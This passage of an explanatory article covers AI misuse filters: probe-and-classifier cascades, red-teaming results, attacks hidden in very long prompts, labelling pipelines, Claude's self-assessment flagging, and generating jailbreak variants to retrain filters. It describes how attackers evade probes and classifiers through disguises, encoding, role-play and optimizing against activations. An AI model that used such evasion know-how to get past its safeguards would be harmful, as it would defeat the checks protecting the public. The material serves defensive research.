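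If the classifier had been less certain and scored the exchange at −1, the final score would have been 0.65, and the system would have blocked the reply even though the classifier considered it probably harmless. In the earlier cascade, the second tier's score alone decided the outcome. Here the probe's score also counts, and it is already fairly high for every escalated exchange, so the classifier has to be confident that an exchange is harmless to overrule the probe. The formula doesn't help catch harmful exchanges that the probe scores low, because the classifier never runs on them.

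### What the production system costs

Anthropic tested the system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which records a filter's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The system used about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the earlier cascade.

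The cost formula for a cascade, c1 + e × c2, gives nearly the same answer. The earlier cascade cost 0.43 times as much as running the second tier on everything. A probe makes c1 practically zero, and only 5.5% of traffic reaches the second tier, so the cost falls to 0.055, which is 7.9 times less. Halving the escalation rate saved little in the earlier cascade but would now cut the cost almost in half.

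Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4.0 with the system would add roughly 1% to the compute used. A smaller assistant uses less compute for each reply, so the same second-tier classifier would add a larger percentage.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues counted one high-risk vulnerability, using the same definition as before, and it took 30 hours to find. No attack succeeded on all eight forbidden questions.

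One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a rate of about 5 per million, the lowest of Anthropic's four designs. But the 95% range runs from 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the measured rates of the other three. At the oldest design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities, and a system no better than that design would do at least this well about one time in nine. The earlier cascade's rate would have produced about 1.7, so finding one is consistent with the two cascades being equally robust. The result therefore supports the claim that Anthropic cut computation eightfold without any visible loss of robustness, but not the claim that the new design is the "most robust".

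The test was also narrow, since all the questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful requests in those fields are unusual and use a distinctive vocabulary, whereas in cybersecurity they may look much like a professional's ordinary work. Anthropic designed the system, wrote the rules for the test and graded the answers with its own procedure. The researchers thank FAR.AI and the British and American government testing institutes for attacking versions of the system, but they don't report those groups' results separately. Independent results would be especially useful because expert attackers outside the bounty programme had already beaten the earlier cascade.

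Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, since an attacker can influence what a model writes more easily than what happens inside it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) cite counterexamples from earlier research, in which attackers who knew about a monitor of this kind managed to optimize against the activations themselves. That is easier for someone who can inspect the model than for a customer of a commercial assistant, so the argument may still hold for most attackers.

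### Probes on very long prompts

Others had already combined probes with monitors that need more compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes its cascade of probes and language models as the first for monitoring. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) puts the cascade inside the probe. A simple weighted sum settles the clear cases, and the probe computes further terms, which combine several activations, only for ambiguous ones. On four models with up to 30 billion parameters, these probes matched or outperformed small neural-network probes of the same size.

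Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, provides the most useful comparison with Anthropic's work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in its Gemini assistant, so two large developers have judged the method practical enough for real products.

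Kramár and colleagues found that a probe can work well on short prompts and fail almost completely on long ones. They hid short harmful requests in large amounts of code and built harmless long prompts in a similar way. The prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. An ordinary linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks. If 50 harmful tokens score 5 and 900,000 others score −3, the harmful ones raise the average by only 0.0004.

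The researchers' preferred design computes a weighted average of the scores within each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages. The weights come from a small neural network that learns which tokens matter. Using the highest single score anywhere in the prompt instead would give a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens hundreds of thousands of chances to cause a false alarm.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks disguised by a language model missed |
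|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Preferred probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe handled long prompts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a complete language model, for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Its training data contained no long prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

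Anthropic's probe also uses a running average during a reply, but the 13.6% in the table can't be applied to it, because Anthropic trained its probe with the weighted penalty and on all layers. Anthropic also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens when it compared probes and classifiers, so it didn't test either on prompts as long as Google's.

Google's cascade uses the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low and sends only the uncertain prompts to the language model, Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, where a false flag on ordinary traffic counts as ten times worse than a missed attack. A cheaper setting also did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the safer conclusion is that the cascade was about as accurate as Flash and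 much cheaper.

The table's last column shows a weakness that the new design did not fix. The preferred probe missed more than two in five disguised attacks, twice as many as Flash did, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They also studied only what users send, whereas Anthropic's probe keeps scoring while the assistant writes, which gives it another chance to detect a disguised request.

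### How many attacks a probe catches within a fixed budget

Researchers often summarize a classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. A poor filter can still have a high AUROC, because the measure averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too much harmless traffic. A first tier can escalate only a limited share of traffic, for example about 5%, so it should be judged by how many attacks it catches at that rate.

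Tehabsim and colleagues measured this for linear probes on four older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes' average AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.95. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts, the probes caught on average 40% to 71% of attacks from twelve published families. With it set to flag 1%, they caught 19% to 42%.

The probes also flagged too many harmless prompts because the researchers chose the threshold on the wrong data. They set it to flag 5% of a tidy collection of written instructions, but at that threshold the probes flagged 12% to 26% of harmless prompts from real users. If these probes were the first tier, the second tier would need two to five times as much compute.

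These probes were much simpler than Anthropic's. Tehabsim and colleagues trained them on 1,600 prompts, used one layer, and kept the tested attack families out of the training data. Their results show how badly a basic probe can generalize, and a developer with more varied data should do better. Some of the failures may also be fixable with little extra compute. At the 1% setting, the probes caught none of one family of suffix attacks, but a simple check for improbable text caught all of them on three of the models and a quarter on the fourth. The check did poorly on attacks written in fluent language.

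Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a more extreme example, involving an AI agent that might obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went wrong at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the test as too small to be conclusive. In two of Gao's four settings, though, reading activations substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates.

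Gao also points out that false alarms accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate and the errors are independent, a harmless task checked ten times has a 40% chance of triggering at least one alarm. A developer therefore has to set the threshold for the whole exchange or task, even if the probe produces a score at every token.

Probes may also respond to how a request sounds. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts relied heavily on trigger words and on the phrasing of instructions. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share the same alarming words. These probes clearly beat a classifier that saw only the text. On a new set of prompts, their advantage was smaller, in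 some models almost nothing, and they flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. These false alarms fit Anthropic's observation about harmless science questions and are a good reason to let a probe escalate such requests but not refuse them.

More training data seems to help activation monitors. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) covers 15 models and a published activation monitor called Latent Guard. Activation monitors were nearly perfect on prompts like those in their training data. On reworded prompts, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful ones, while the models refused 32% at the same false-alarm rate. But a probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind no longer lost accuracy when attackers only changed how a request was framed, and it did better on those prompts than classifiers that used a general numerical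 summary of the text.

A filter adds protection only when the assistant would otherwise have answered a harmful request. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that both probes and text classifiers caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered, whether explicit or veiled. A filter's recall on a list of harmful prompts can therefore overstate how much protection it adds. Red-teaming a complete system avoids this mistake by counting only the harmful answers that reach the user, but it can't show how much of the protection comes from the probe and how much from the assistant's own refusals.

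## Where do the real examples come from, and who labels them?

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and the easiest ones to get are public collections of offensive or dangerous text. When OpenAI built its moderation classifiers in 2022, Markov and colleagues found that models trained on such collections did poorly on production traffic. Customers' prompts were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. So developers also have to find examples of misuse and attacks in real traffic, though every method of finding them misses some.

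### Six sources and what each one misses

The most direct source is the live filter, which has already picked out the exchanges it blocked. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, according to Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026). The company later included the case in its public report on misuse. The developer can also use flagged exchanges to find harmless requests that the filter blocks. But these exchanges include nothing that the filter let through, so a classifier trained only on its own flags would mostly learn to catch what it already catches.

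A later review of stored conversations can find those misses, because the developer can take its time and use a much stronger model. Anthropic did this after running some 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapons filters off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message people had sent in the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

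A developer who took all 1,197 transcripts for real misuse would have badly overestimated how much there was. The random sample is also too small to rule misuse out. It found nothing in 30 of 378 transcripts, but about 30 of the rest could still be bad. That possibility matters because Anthropic concedes that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its suppliers.

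User reports have a different bias, because they come mainly from people whom the safeguards have annoyed. Anthropic, for example, asks people to press a thumbs button or send written feedback if Claude ends a conversation in a surprising way, but someone who has just got help with a crime has no reason to do either. User reports are therefore more useful as examples of harmless text than of harmful text.

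Bug bounties pay outsiders to break the filter. The developer gets attacks that succeeded and already knows that the senders wanted forbidden help. But participants target the questions the company has set and use the kinds of strategy that earn the most money. Anthropic ran bounties against its biological weapons classifiers from April 20 to September 11, 2026, and compared the results with those of an automated red-teaming system. The company's goal was a method that found at least as much as hundreds of bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as completed on October 6, by the company's own assessment. An automated system can attack every new version of a filter, but it may keep reusing the same few ideas.

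Hired red-teamers can work on whatever worries the developer, including harms that no bounty covers, and they can explain what they were trying to do. But their examples reflect their instructions, so the examples can't show how often real users attempt the same thing.

Threat intelligence comes from investigators who follow particular groups of attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking to fraud. Anthropic used the cases to strengthen its own safeguards and shared some of the intelligence with authorities and industry partners, so one developer's investigation can supply another with examples. The company chose the most notable and novel cases for the report, so a classifier trained on these alone would get few examples of everyday misuse.

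### Choosing which exchanges to label

People can label only a tiny part of production traffic, and if they label a random sample, they spend nearly all their time on harmless text. Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the examples that will train the next one.

They drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with their latest classifier. They then chose texts for labelling in three ways:

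- **At random**, so that part of the training data kept the same mix as real traffic.
- **Above a threshold**, by drawing at random from texts with a high score for some kind of harm.
- **Where the classifier was unsure**, by taking texts with scores closest to 0.5.

People labelled the chosen texts, and the researchers retrained the classifier and started again with new traffic.

The classifier learns little from a harmful text that it already scores at 0.99. It learns more from a harmless text with the same score, which corrects a mistake, or from a text near 0.5, which helps it learn where the boundary lies. Only the random sample can contain a harmful text that the classifier scored near zero, but finding one takes a lot of reading. Self-harm appeared in 0.09% of random samples, so people would have to read about 1,100 texts to find one example, and the classifier might already recognize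 it.

Heavy users could still have dominated the selection, so the researchers grouped the texts by certain metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size. If each group were one customer's texts, a customer who sent 10,000 texts would get 10 times the weight of one who sent 100, instead of 100 times.

To test the method, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and ran three rounds of training. In each round they scored 500,000 production texts and selected about 2,000 for labelling. They did the whole experiment again with purely random selection:

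| Type of content | Share of random selection | Share of active-learning selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening or violent hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 |

In a batch of 2,000 texts, active learning would find about 37 that involve self-harm, while random selection would find about two. The classifier trained on the actively selected texts also improved more in every category. But this roughly 20-fold difference is in the number of harmful examples found per label, and the classifier already scored many of those examples highly, so it did not become 20 times better at finding harm it had missed.

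Another of their experiments gives an idea of how much real examples help. The researchers trained a classifier on about 90,000 public texts, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, and finally 60,000 labelled texts from production. They measured its AUPRC, which is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all levels of recall, and has a maximum of 1. For self-harm, the score was 0.063 with public data alone, 0.086 once the synthetic texts were added, and 0.621 once the production texts were added too. The amount of data can't explain that jump, since the synthetic set was slightly larger than the production set. The comparison is a little unfair to synthetic data, because the researchers had written much of it to fix errors on hateful content. For violence, the production texts raised the score only from 0.532 to 0.640.

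### Asking the assistant about its own conversation

In OpenAI's procedure, a separate classifier picked out the texts worth a closer look. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used the assistant itself for this, with a method called self-assessment that it announced in October. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain how it works. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a compact record, which contains:

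- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- the kind of harm
- a priority score for human review
- whether Claude refused
- one sentence on what led to the assessment.

Users don't see this record. The system runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic and on every Claude model released since Fable 5, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

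The check takes little compute because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory, so only the instruction and the short answer need new computation. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, reports that each check uses ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% more compute. A flagged conversation presumably needs more than ten tokens, since the record includes a sentence of explanation.

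Prothom Alo compares this with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which matches the extra compute used by the first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's newer cascade, with a probe as its first tier, would add only about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0, and it can stop a reply. Self-assessment therefore uses at least as much compute as the best live filter, but it covers many kinds of harm besides weapons.

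Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a language model that follows written instructions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two models. A harmful conversation that both miss doesn't lower the 78%, and one that only self-assessment flags presumably counts as a false positive.

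A false-positive rate of 1% is high for a system that checks everything. On 10 million exchanges it produces about 100,000 false flags, and the share of flags that are right depends on how common harm is:

| Harmful exchanges | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 780 | about 100,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,800 | about 99,900 | 7% |
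| 1 in 100 | 78,000 | 99,000 | 44% |

The first row may be realistic for the gravest harms, and the last row for a broad policy that covers everything from insults to fraud. Reading 100,000 false flags at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or a week's work for 125 people. The priority score makes the queue manageable because reviewers can start with the highest-scoring flags, and a developer can have a stronger classifier recheck the rest before anyone reads them.

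A person whose harmless conversation lands in this queue loses some privacy but still gets an answer. If the same signal blocked replies, about 100,000 harmless requests would fail. Anthropic's live cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic in its shadow deployment, which would be 5,000 of the 10 million, including both correct and mistaken flags. The self-assessment also comes after the reply, which the user may already have read. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment only to find conversations for further investigation, Business Today reports, and leaves blocking to its real-time safeguards.

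Flags become much more informative when several come from one account. If false flags were independent, a harmless account with 20 conversations would have less than a one-in-700,000 chance of getting five or more. They aren't independent, since the model may flag a toxicologist's questions every day, so a person still has to review the account. But combining flags can reveal a large operation even when the signal is too noisy to judge a single conversation. According to Prothom Alo, self-assessment in August 2026 found more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse that were linked to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to law enforcement.

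Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has also helped them improve their other classifiers. The record of whether Claude refused should help with this. If self-assessment flags an exchange that Claude answered and the live filter let through, two safeguards have probably failed, so the exchange is a good candidate for labelling.

The method may also find harms for which it has no training examples. Prothom Alo describes a test where researchers removed some examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of those threats. The result is encouraging, but fraud and hacking are old crimes that Claude certainly encountered in other text, so a new kind of misuse would be a harder test.

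Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as Claude does, because the same model holds the conversation and judges it. But a false story that leads Claude to give harmful help may also lead it to judge the conversation safe. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the system can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get around it.

### Turning a policy into labels

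After a developer chooses its examples, someone has to label them. Anthropic's Safeguards team, which does this kind of work, includes engineers and specialists in policy, enforcement and threat intelligence. The team starts from a written policy, and if a policy is vague, labellers have to rely on their own judgement. Markov and colleagues divided their categories by severity. Under hateful content, they separated calls for violence from derogatory stereotypes, and they allowed commentary that quoted hateful remarks. Outside annotators labelled the texts, and OpenAI's auditors checked a selection. Cases on which the two groups disagreed were discussed in regular meetings, and the researchers used them to clarify the instructions.

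Raw agreement is a bad measure of label quality when harm is rare. Because 96.6% of randomly selected texts were safe, an annotator who marked every text safe without reading it would agree with a perfect auditor almost 97% of the time. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the classifier had rated as probably harmful. The first group included harmless texts that had been mislabelled, and the second included harmful texts that the annotators had overlooked.

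The researchers also looked for errors in the training set. They split it in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They then audited some of the texts where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed texts.

A classifier can learn the wrong rule even from correctly labeled examples. In OpenAI's training data, 21 texts contained the phrase "all immigrants", and 17 of them were hateful, which may explain why the classifier flagged the phrase even when it appeared alone. Bounties and red-teaming carry the same risk because they supply mostly attacks, which a developer has to balance with harmless texts that use the same words.

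Language models now do part of the labelling, since they are fast and can read very long conversations. In its safety tests, Anthropic has models grade Claude's replies and people check the grades. The company also recommends comparing AI graders with human experts, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Without that comparison, some errors are very hard to spot, because if the labelling model always misjudges a certain kind of question, a classifier trained on its labels will learn the same mistake, and a test labelled by the same model won't reveal it. Unreliable labels can make a classifier worse, as Markov and colleagues found when they added a large number of machine-written texts to the training data and assumed that each one matched its instructions.

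Labels also need to record more than whether the assistant refused. Ryan quotes Anthropic's view that declining to engage with a user in crisis is a failure. In biology and cybersecurity, the company wants Claude to help with legitimate requests while leaving out operational details, so the person labelling a reply has to judge what it would enable someone to do. People also extract harmful information gradually, and a message that looks harmless alone can be one step in an attack. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, mentions an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which the attackers divided the work among several AI agents. In a case like that, perhaps no single exchange deserves a "harmful" label.

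The chikungunya application was also difficult because the harm depended partly on who was asking. The project would have altered the virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic said such work could help develop vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, which was one reason Anthropic was suspicious.

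If labels depend on the applicant's institution, a classifier will learn to base its decisions on what people say about where they work, and anyone can claim to work at a vaccine laboratory. It is safer to label a text by what the answer would enable and to handle identity separately, for example by giving researchers a less restrictive filter once the developer has verified who they are. The ordinary filter will then block legitimate scientists who haven't been verified. Anthropic seems to accept this to some extent, since Mint reports that its latest models have stronger safeguards against biology research that could also be used to make weapons.

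### What developers may keep

Whether a flagged conversation can become training data depends on the account it came from. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms let users opt out of having their chats train Claude, but the company could still use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content. Its policy was to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms for developers who build on its models, the company could store their traffic for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but would not train on it by default. These periods may have changed since then. Self-assessment gathers no additional user data, according to Business Today, but Anthropic may retain the conversations it flags for investigation.

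Some business customers get much stricter data terms. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a test version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for misuse spread over many requests. Abdullahi reports that the conversations go into storage that the customer controls, and that Anthropic neither trains on them nor lets its staff read them. The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and tells Anthropic whether the flags were right. This feedback could help it adjust a threshold, but without the text Anthropic gets no new example to train a classifier on.

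Privacy-preserving summaries, like the machine-written ones in Anthropic's account reviews, are a compromise between reading conversations and ignoring them. Anthropic has published a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, from around 235,000 people. In a pilot of Anthropic Insights, a programme for outside researchers, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 from Claude Code for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the plans first. The pilot left out business and API customers, and the Claude Code sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

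A summary may show that dozens of accounts have begun asking about the same scam, but it leaves out most of the wording that a classifier has to recognize. The developer must either go back to the original conversations, if its policies allow that, or have a language model write new examples that fit the description.

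## How does one observed attack become a filter for a whole family of attacks?

Suppose a user gets past the filter by hiding a request for a forged passport in a long role-play, and a reviewer finds the exchange. The developer could label it harmful, add it to the training data and retrain the filter. The filter would then catch the same text if someone sent it again, but it might miss a request for malware in the same role-play. A jailbreak combines a harmful request with a disguise, and a classifier can't learn from one example which parts matter. It may learn to react to passports, a character's name or the length of the prompt.

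The same ambiguity can make a test misleading. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that all the prompts in one published collection of suffix attacks contained the same request and differed mainly in their suffixes. A detector could do well on that collection by recognizing the request alone, so they built a version with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the suffix.

Sharma and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to train an assistant, rather than a filter, on successful attacks. The training did not reliably carry over from one setting to another, for example from ordinary text to code.

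A classifier needs many examples that share the attack's disguise and differ in everything else. Developers rarely have them when an attack first appears, but a language model can write them, a process called proliferation.

### From one prompt to a thousand

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Rapid Response*. Attackers had publicly broken several new defences within hours of their release, so the researchers proposed that developers watch for new attacks and close each one quickly, instead of relying on a filter that nobody can beat. Their procedure has five steps:

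1. A language model reads the observed attack and summarizes its strategy.
2. The model writes new prompts that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests.
3. The developer adds harmless queries, about as many as there are attacks.
4. The developer retrains the classifier on the mixture.
5. The developer resets the threshold so that the filter refuses no more requests than it did before.

The second step removes most of the ambiguity. If the same role-play appears in requests involving forged passports, malware and stolen identities, the classifier can't fit all the labels by detecting passports, because what the examples have in common is the role-play.

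But the classifier could then flag every long role-play as an attack. The harmless queries are meant to prevent this, and they work best if some of them are role-plays too. A random sample of ordinary queries may contain very few role-plays.

The last step makes the comparison with the old filter fair. Suppose the old filter stopped 20 of 10,000 harmless requests and the retrained one stops 60 at the same threshold, because half of its training examples were attacks. The retrained filter would probably catch more attacks even if it were no better at telling them from harmless requests. Raising its threshold until it too stops only 20 harmless requests removes that advantage, so any remaining improvement comes from telling the two apart more accurately.

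Some of the generated variants are harmless. Peng and colleagues show one that had become too vague to be harmful, and another that asked for help making a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. They don't describe a step that removes such variants, so the classifier may have trained on harmless requests labelled as attacks. Sharma and colleagues later warned that low-quality attacks can make a classifier worse. They recommend testing generated attacks on a model without safety training to confirm that the attacks produce harmful answers. This advice comes from their experience, and they say they didn't confirm all of it in controlled experiments.

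### What one example per strategy achieved

To measure how well this works, Peng and colleagues built a test called RapidResponseBench. It uses six published attack strategies:

- automated rewriting by another language model
- hiding a request inside an ordinary task
- persuading the assistant to change its rules
- filling the prompt with examples of compliance
- gradual escalation over several turns
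- encoding.

For each strategy, the researchers prepared a training set of attacks, a test set of the same kind, and a third set that used a modified version of the strategy. Each set covered 100 harmful requests that did not appear in the others.

The guarded models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all behind the same input filter, Llama Guard 2. For each strategy, Llama 3.1 70B made 1,000 attempts at a variant. The researchers compared five ways of using the results:

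| Method | How it uses the attacks and variants | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned filter | Retrains the input classifier on them | Largest reduction in successful attacks, both for known strategies and for modified ones |
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns that match the attacks | Strong on known strategies, clearly weaker on modified ones |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts | Also clearly weaker on modified strategies |
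| Examples in the filter's prompt | Shows the filter the five attacks most similar to each new prompt | Lost less on modified strategies than the patterns did |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder about safety to the user's message | Sometimes did better on modified strategies than on known ones |

With one observed example of each strategy, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for known strategies and 93.6% for modified ones. The filter had never seen the requests in either set.

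The researchers then tested different numbers of variants. With none, the fine-tuned filter let through 12% of attacks, averaged over known and modified strategies. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, it let through about 1.3%. They kept the training set the same size by repeating examples when they had fewer variants, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples, not their number.

These figures also show roughly how much the original examples contributed. If known and modified strategies were equally successful at first, the published reductions imply that about 38% of attacks got past the original filter. Training on the observed examples alone would then have removed about two thirds of those successes, and proliferation about nine tenths of the rest. One example per strategy therefore helps substantially, but a filter that lets through 12% of attacks is still easy to beat.

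Text patterns take almost no computation, and anyone can read them. A language model wrote a pattern for each attack or variant, with up to five tries to make it match the attack without matching any of a fixed set of harmless prompts. With one example per strategy, the patterns cut the success of known attacks more than 15-fold. Automated attacks tend to reuse the same sentences, so a pattern that matches them catches most of these attacks. But if the attacker respells or encodes the words, the pattern no longer matches, even though the strategy is the same. A fine-tuned language model has a better chance of recognizing the strategy in a new wording.

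Using a better model to write the variants helped less consistently than writing more of them. Replacing the weakest model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) lowered attack success against the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, but some increases in size brought no improvement. The other four methods hardly benefited from better models.

### What the experiment leaves out

Peng and colleagues wrote the modified strategies in advance and did not adapt them to the retrained filter, so the results show what happens when an attacker changes something without knowing how the filter has changed. A real attacker would keep trying until something worked. The researchers had altered one strategy because its standard form never got past the original filter, and a similar effort against the new filter might have gotten some of the newly blocked attacks through.

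They also assumed that the developer can recognize a successful attack afterwards, and they treated a language model's verdict on whether an attack had succeeded as correct. If nobody notices a real attack, proliferation has no example to start from.

The effect on harmless users is also uncertain. The fine-tuned filter refused only slightly more harmless queries in testing, but those queries came from WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training queries. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may simply have adapted to WildChat. Refusals could rise more on traffic from a hospital or a security company.

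Even a perfect version of this method lets the first attackers through. That may be acceptable when someone needs weeks of help to do serious damage, because the developer has time to update the filter, but the method is a poor defence when a single answer is enough.

### When the policy has a gap

Proliferation assumes that the policy already forbids the request and that only the disguise is new. But users can get harmful help without a disguise if the policy's writers overlooked the subject. Suppose a fraud policy covers fake invoices but not phone calls in a relative's cloned voice, and a user asks for a script for such a call. A model summarizing the user's strategy would find only a plain question. Variants of that question would be plain questions about other crimes, most of which the filter already catches.

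In this case, rewriting the constitution and generating new training data from it works better. The developer adds cloned-voice fraud to the forbidden content and expands the allowed content to include explanations that help people recognize such calls. A language model then writes requests and replies for both. Sharma and colleagues used another model to remove accidental refusals, because a refusal labelled as a harmful reply would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

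The allowed content needs as much care as the forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues' published constitution for chemical weapons lists cooking, batteries and school chemistry as harmless. It also lists purifying natural gas and scaling up agricultural production, which share words with the forbidden steps in making a weapon. Phishing and fake identity documents count as harmless too, but only for this classifier, which has to learn the limits of its own subject rather than a general idea of crime.

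The system can also apply each new disguise to requests generated from every forbidden category in the constitution. If a constitution has 40 categories and the system knows 25 disguises, it can produce 1,000 combinations, and one more disguise adds 40. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, classifiers generally became more robust as the number of such transformations grew. The researchers could also respond to weaknesses found during development without collecting new examples by hand.

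But generated data reflects a language model's predictions of what people will write. When OpenAI trained its moderation classifiers to detect self-harm, real examples helped far more than generated ones. A developer who finds a gap in the policy should still look for real examples of how people ask about the subject.

Some attacks call for a different kind of classifier rather than new variants or a new policy. Cunningham and colleagues responded to reconstruction and output obfuscation attacks by switching to exchange classifiers.

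### Changing a filter without retraining it

A developer who needs a change within minutes can add new examples or rules to the filter's instructions. In Peng and colleagues' version, the system compares each incoming prompt with its stored attacks and shows the filter the five closest ones. A new attack becomes available for comparison as soon as the developer stores it. If a filter reads its policy at run time, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, the developer can cover a missing category by adding a sentence to the policy.

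Fine-tuning a classifier usually works better than giving a model written instructions, when there is time for it. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers, fine-tuned from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written instructions to act as a filter. They tried the larger model with instructions alone, with a request to reason first, and with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked the most attacks, added the fewest refusals on production traffic and cost the least to run, partly because the model was smaller.

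These shortcuts also require a filter that can follow written instructions, and probes can't. If the first tier is a probe, the developer still has to retrain it on proliferated or constitution-generated data.

### A new classifier in 40 minutes

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) shows how the company has prepared to use proliferation. It describes the safeguards for models that may be able to give people with a basic scientific education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

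Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its first Constitutional Classifiers. It split the prompts by date, generated variants from the earlier half, trained a classifier on those variants and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This is a more realistic test than RapidResponseBench, because people wrote the attacks while trying to win money, and the filter was tested on attacks that came later. But with a split by date, the same people can appear in both halves, and someone who found a promising strategy in the first half probably kept refining it in the second. Cunningham and colleagues' tests of probes avoided this problem by using different red-teamers. The later attacks were also aimed at the old classifier, so Anthropic's result doesn't show how long the new one would remain effective.

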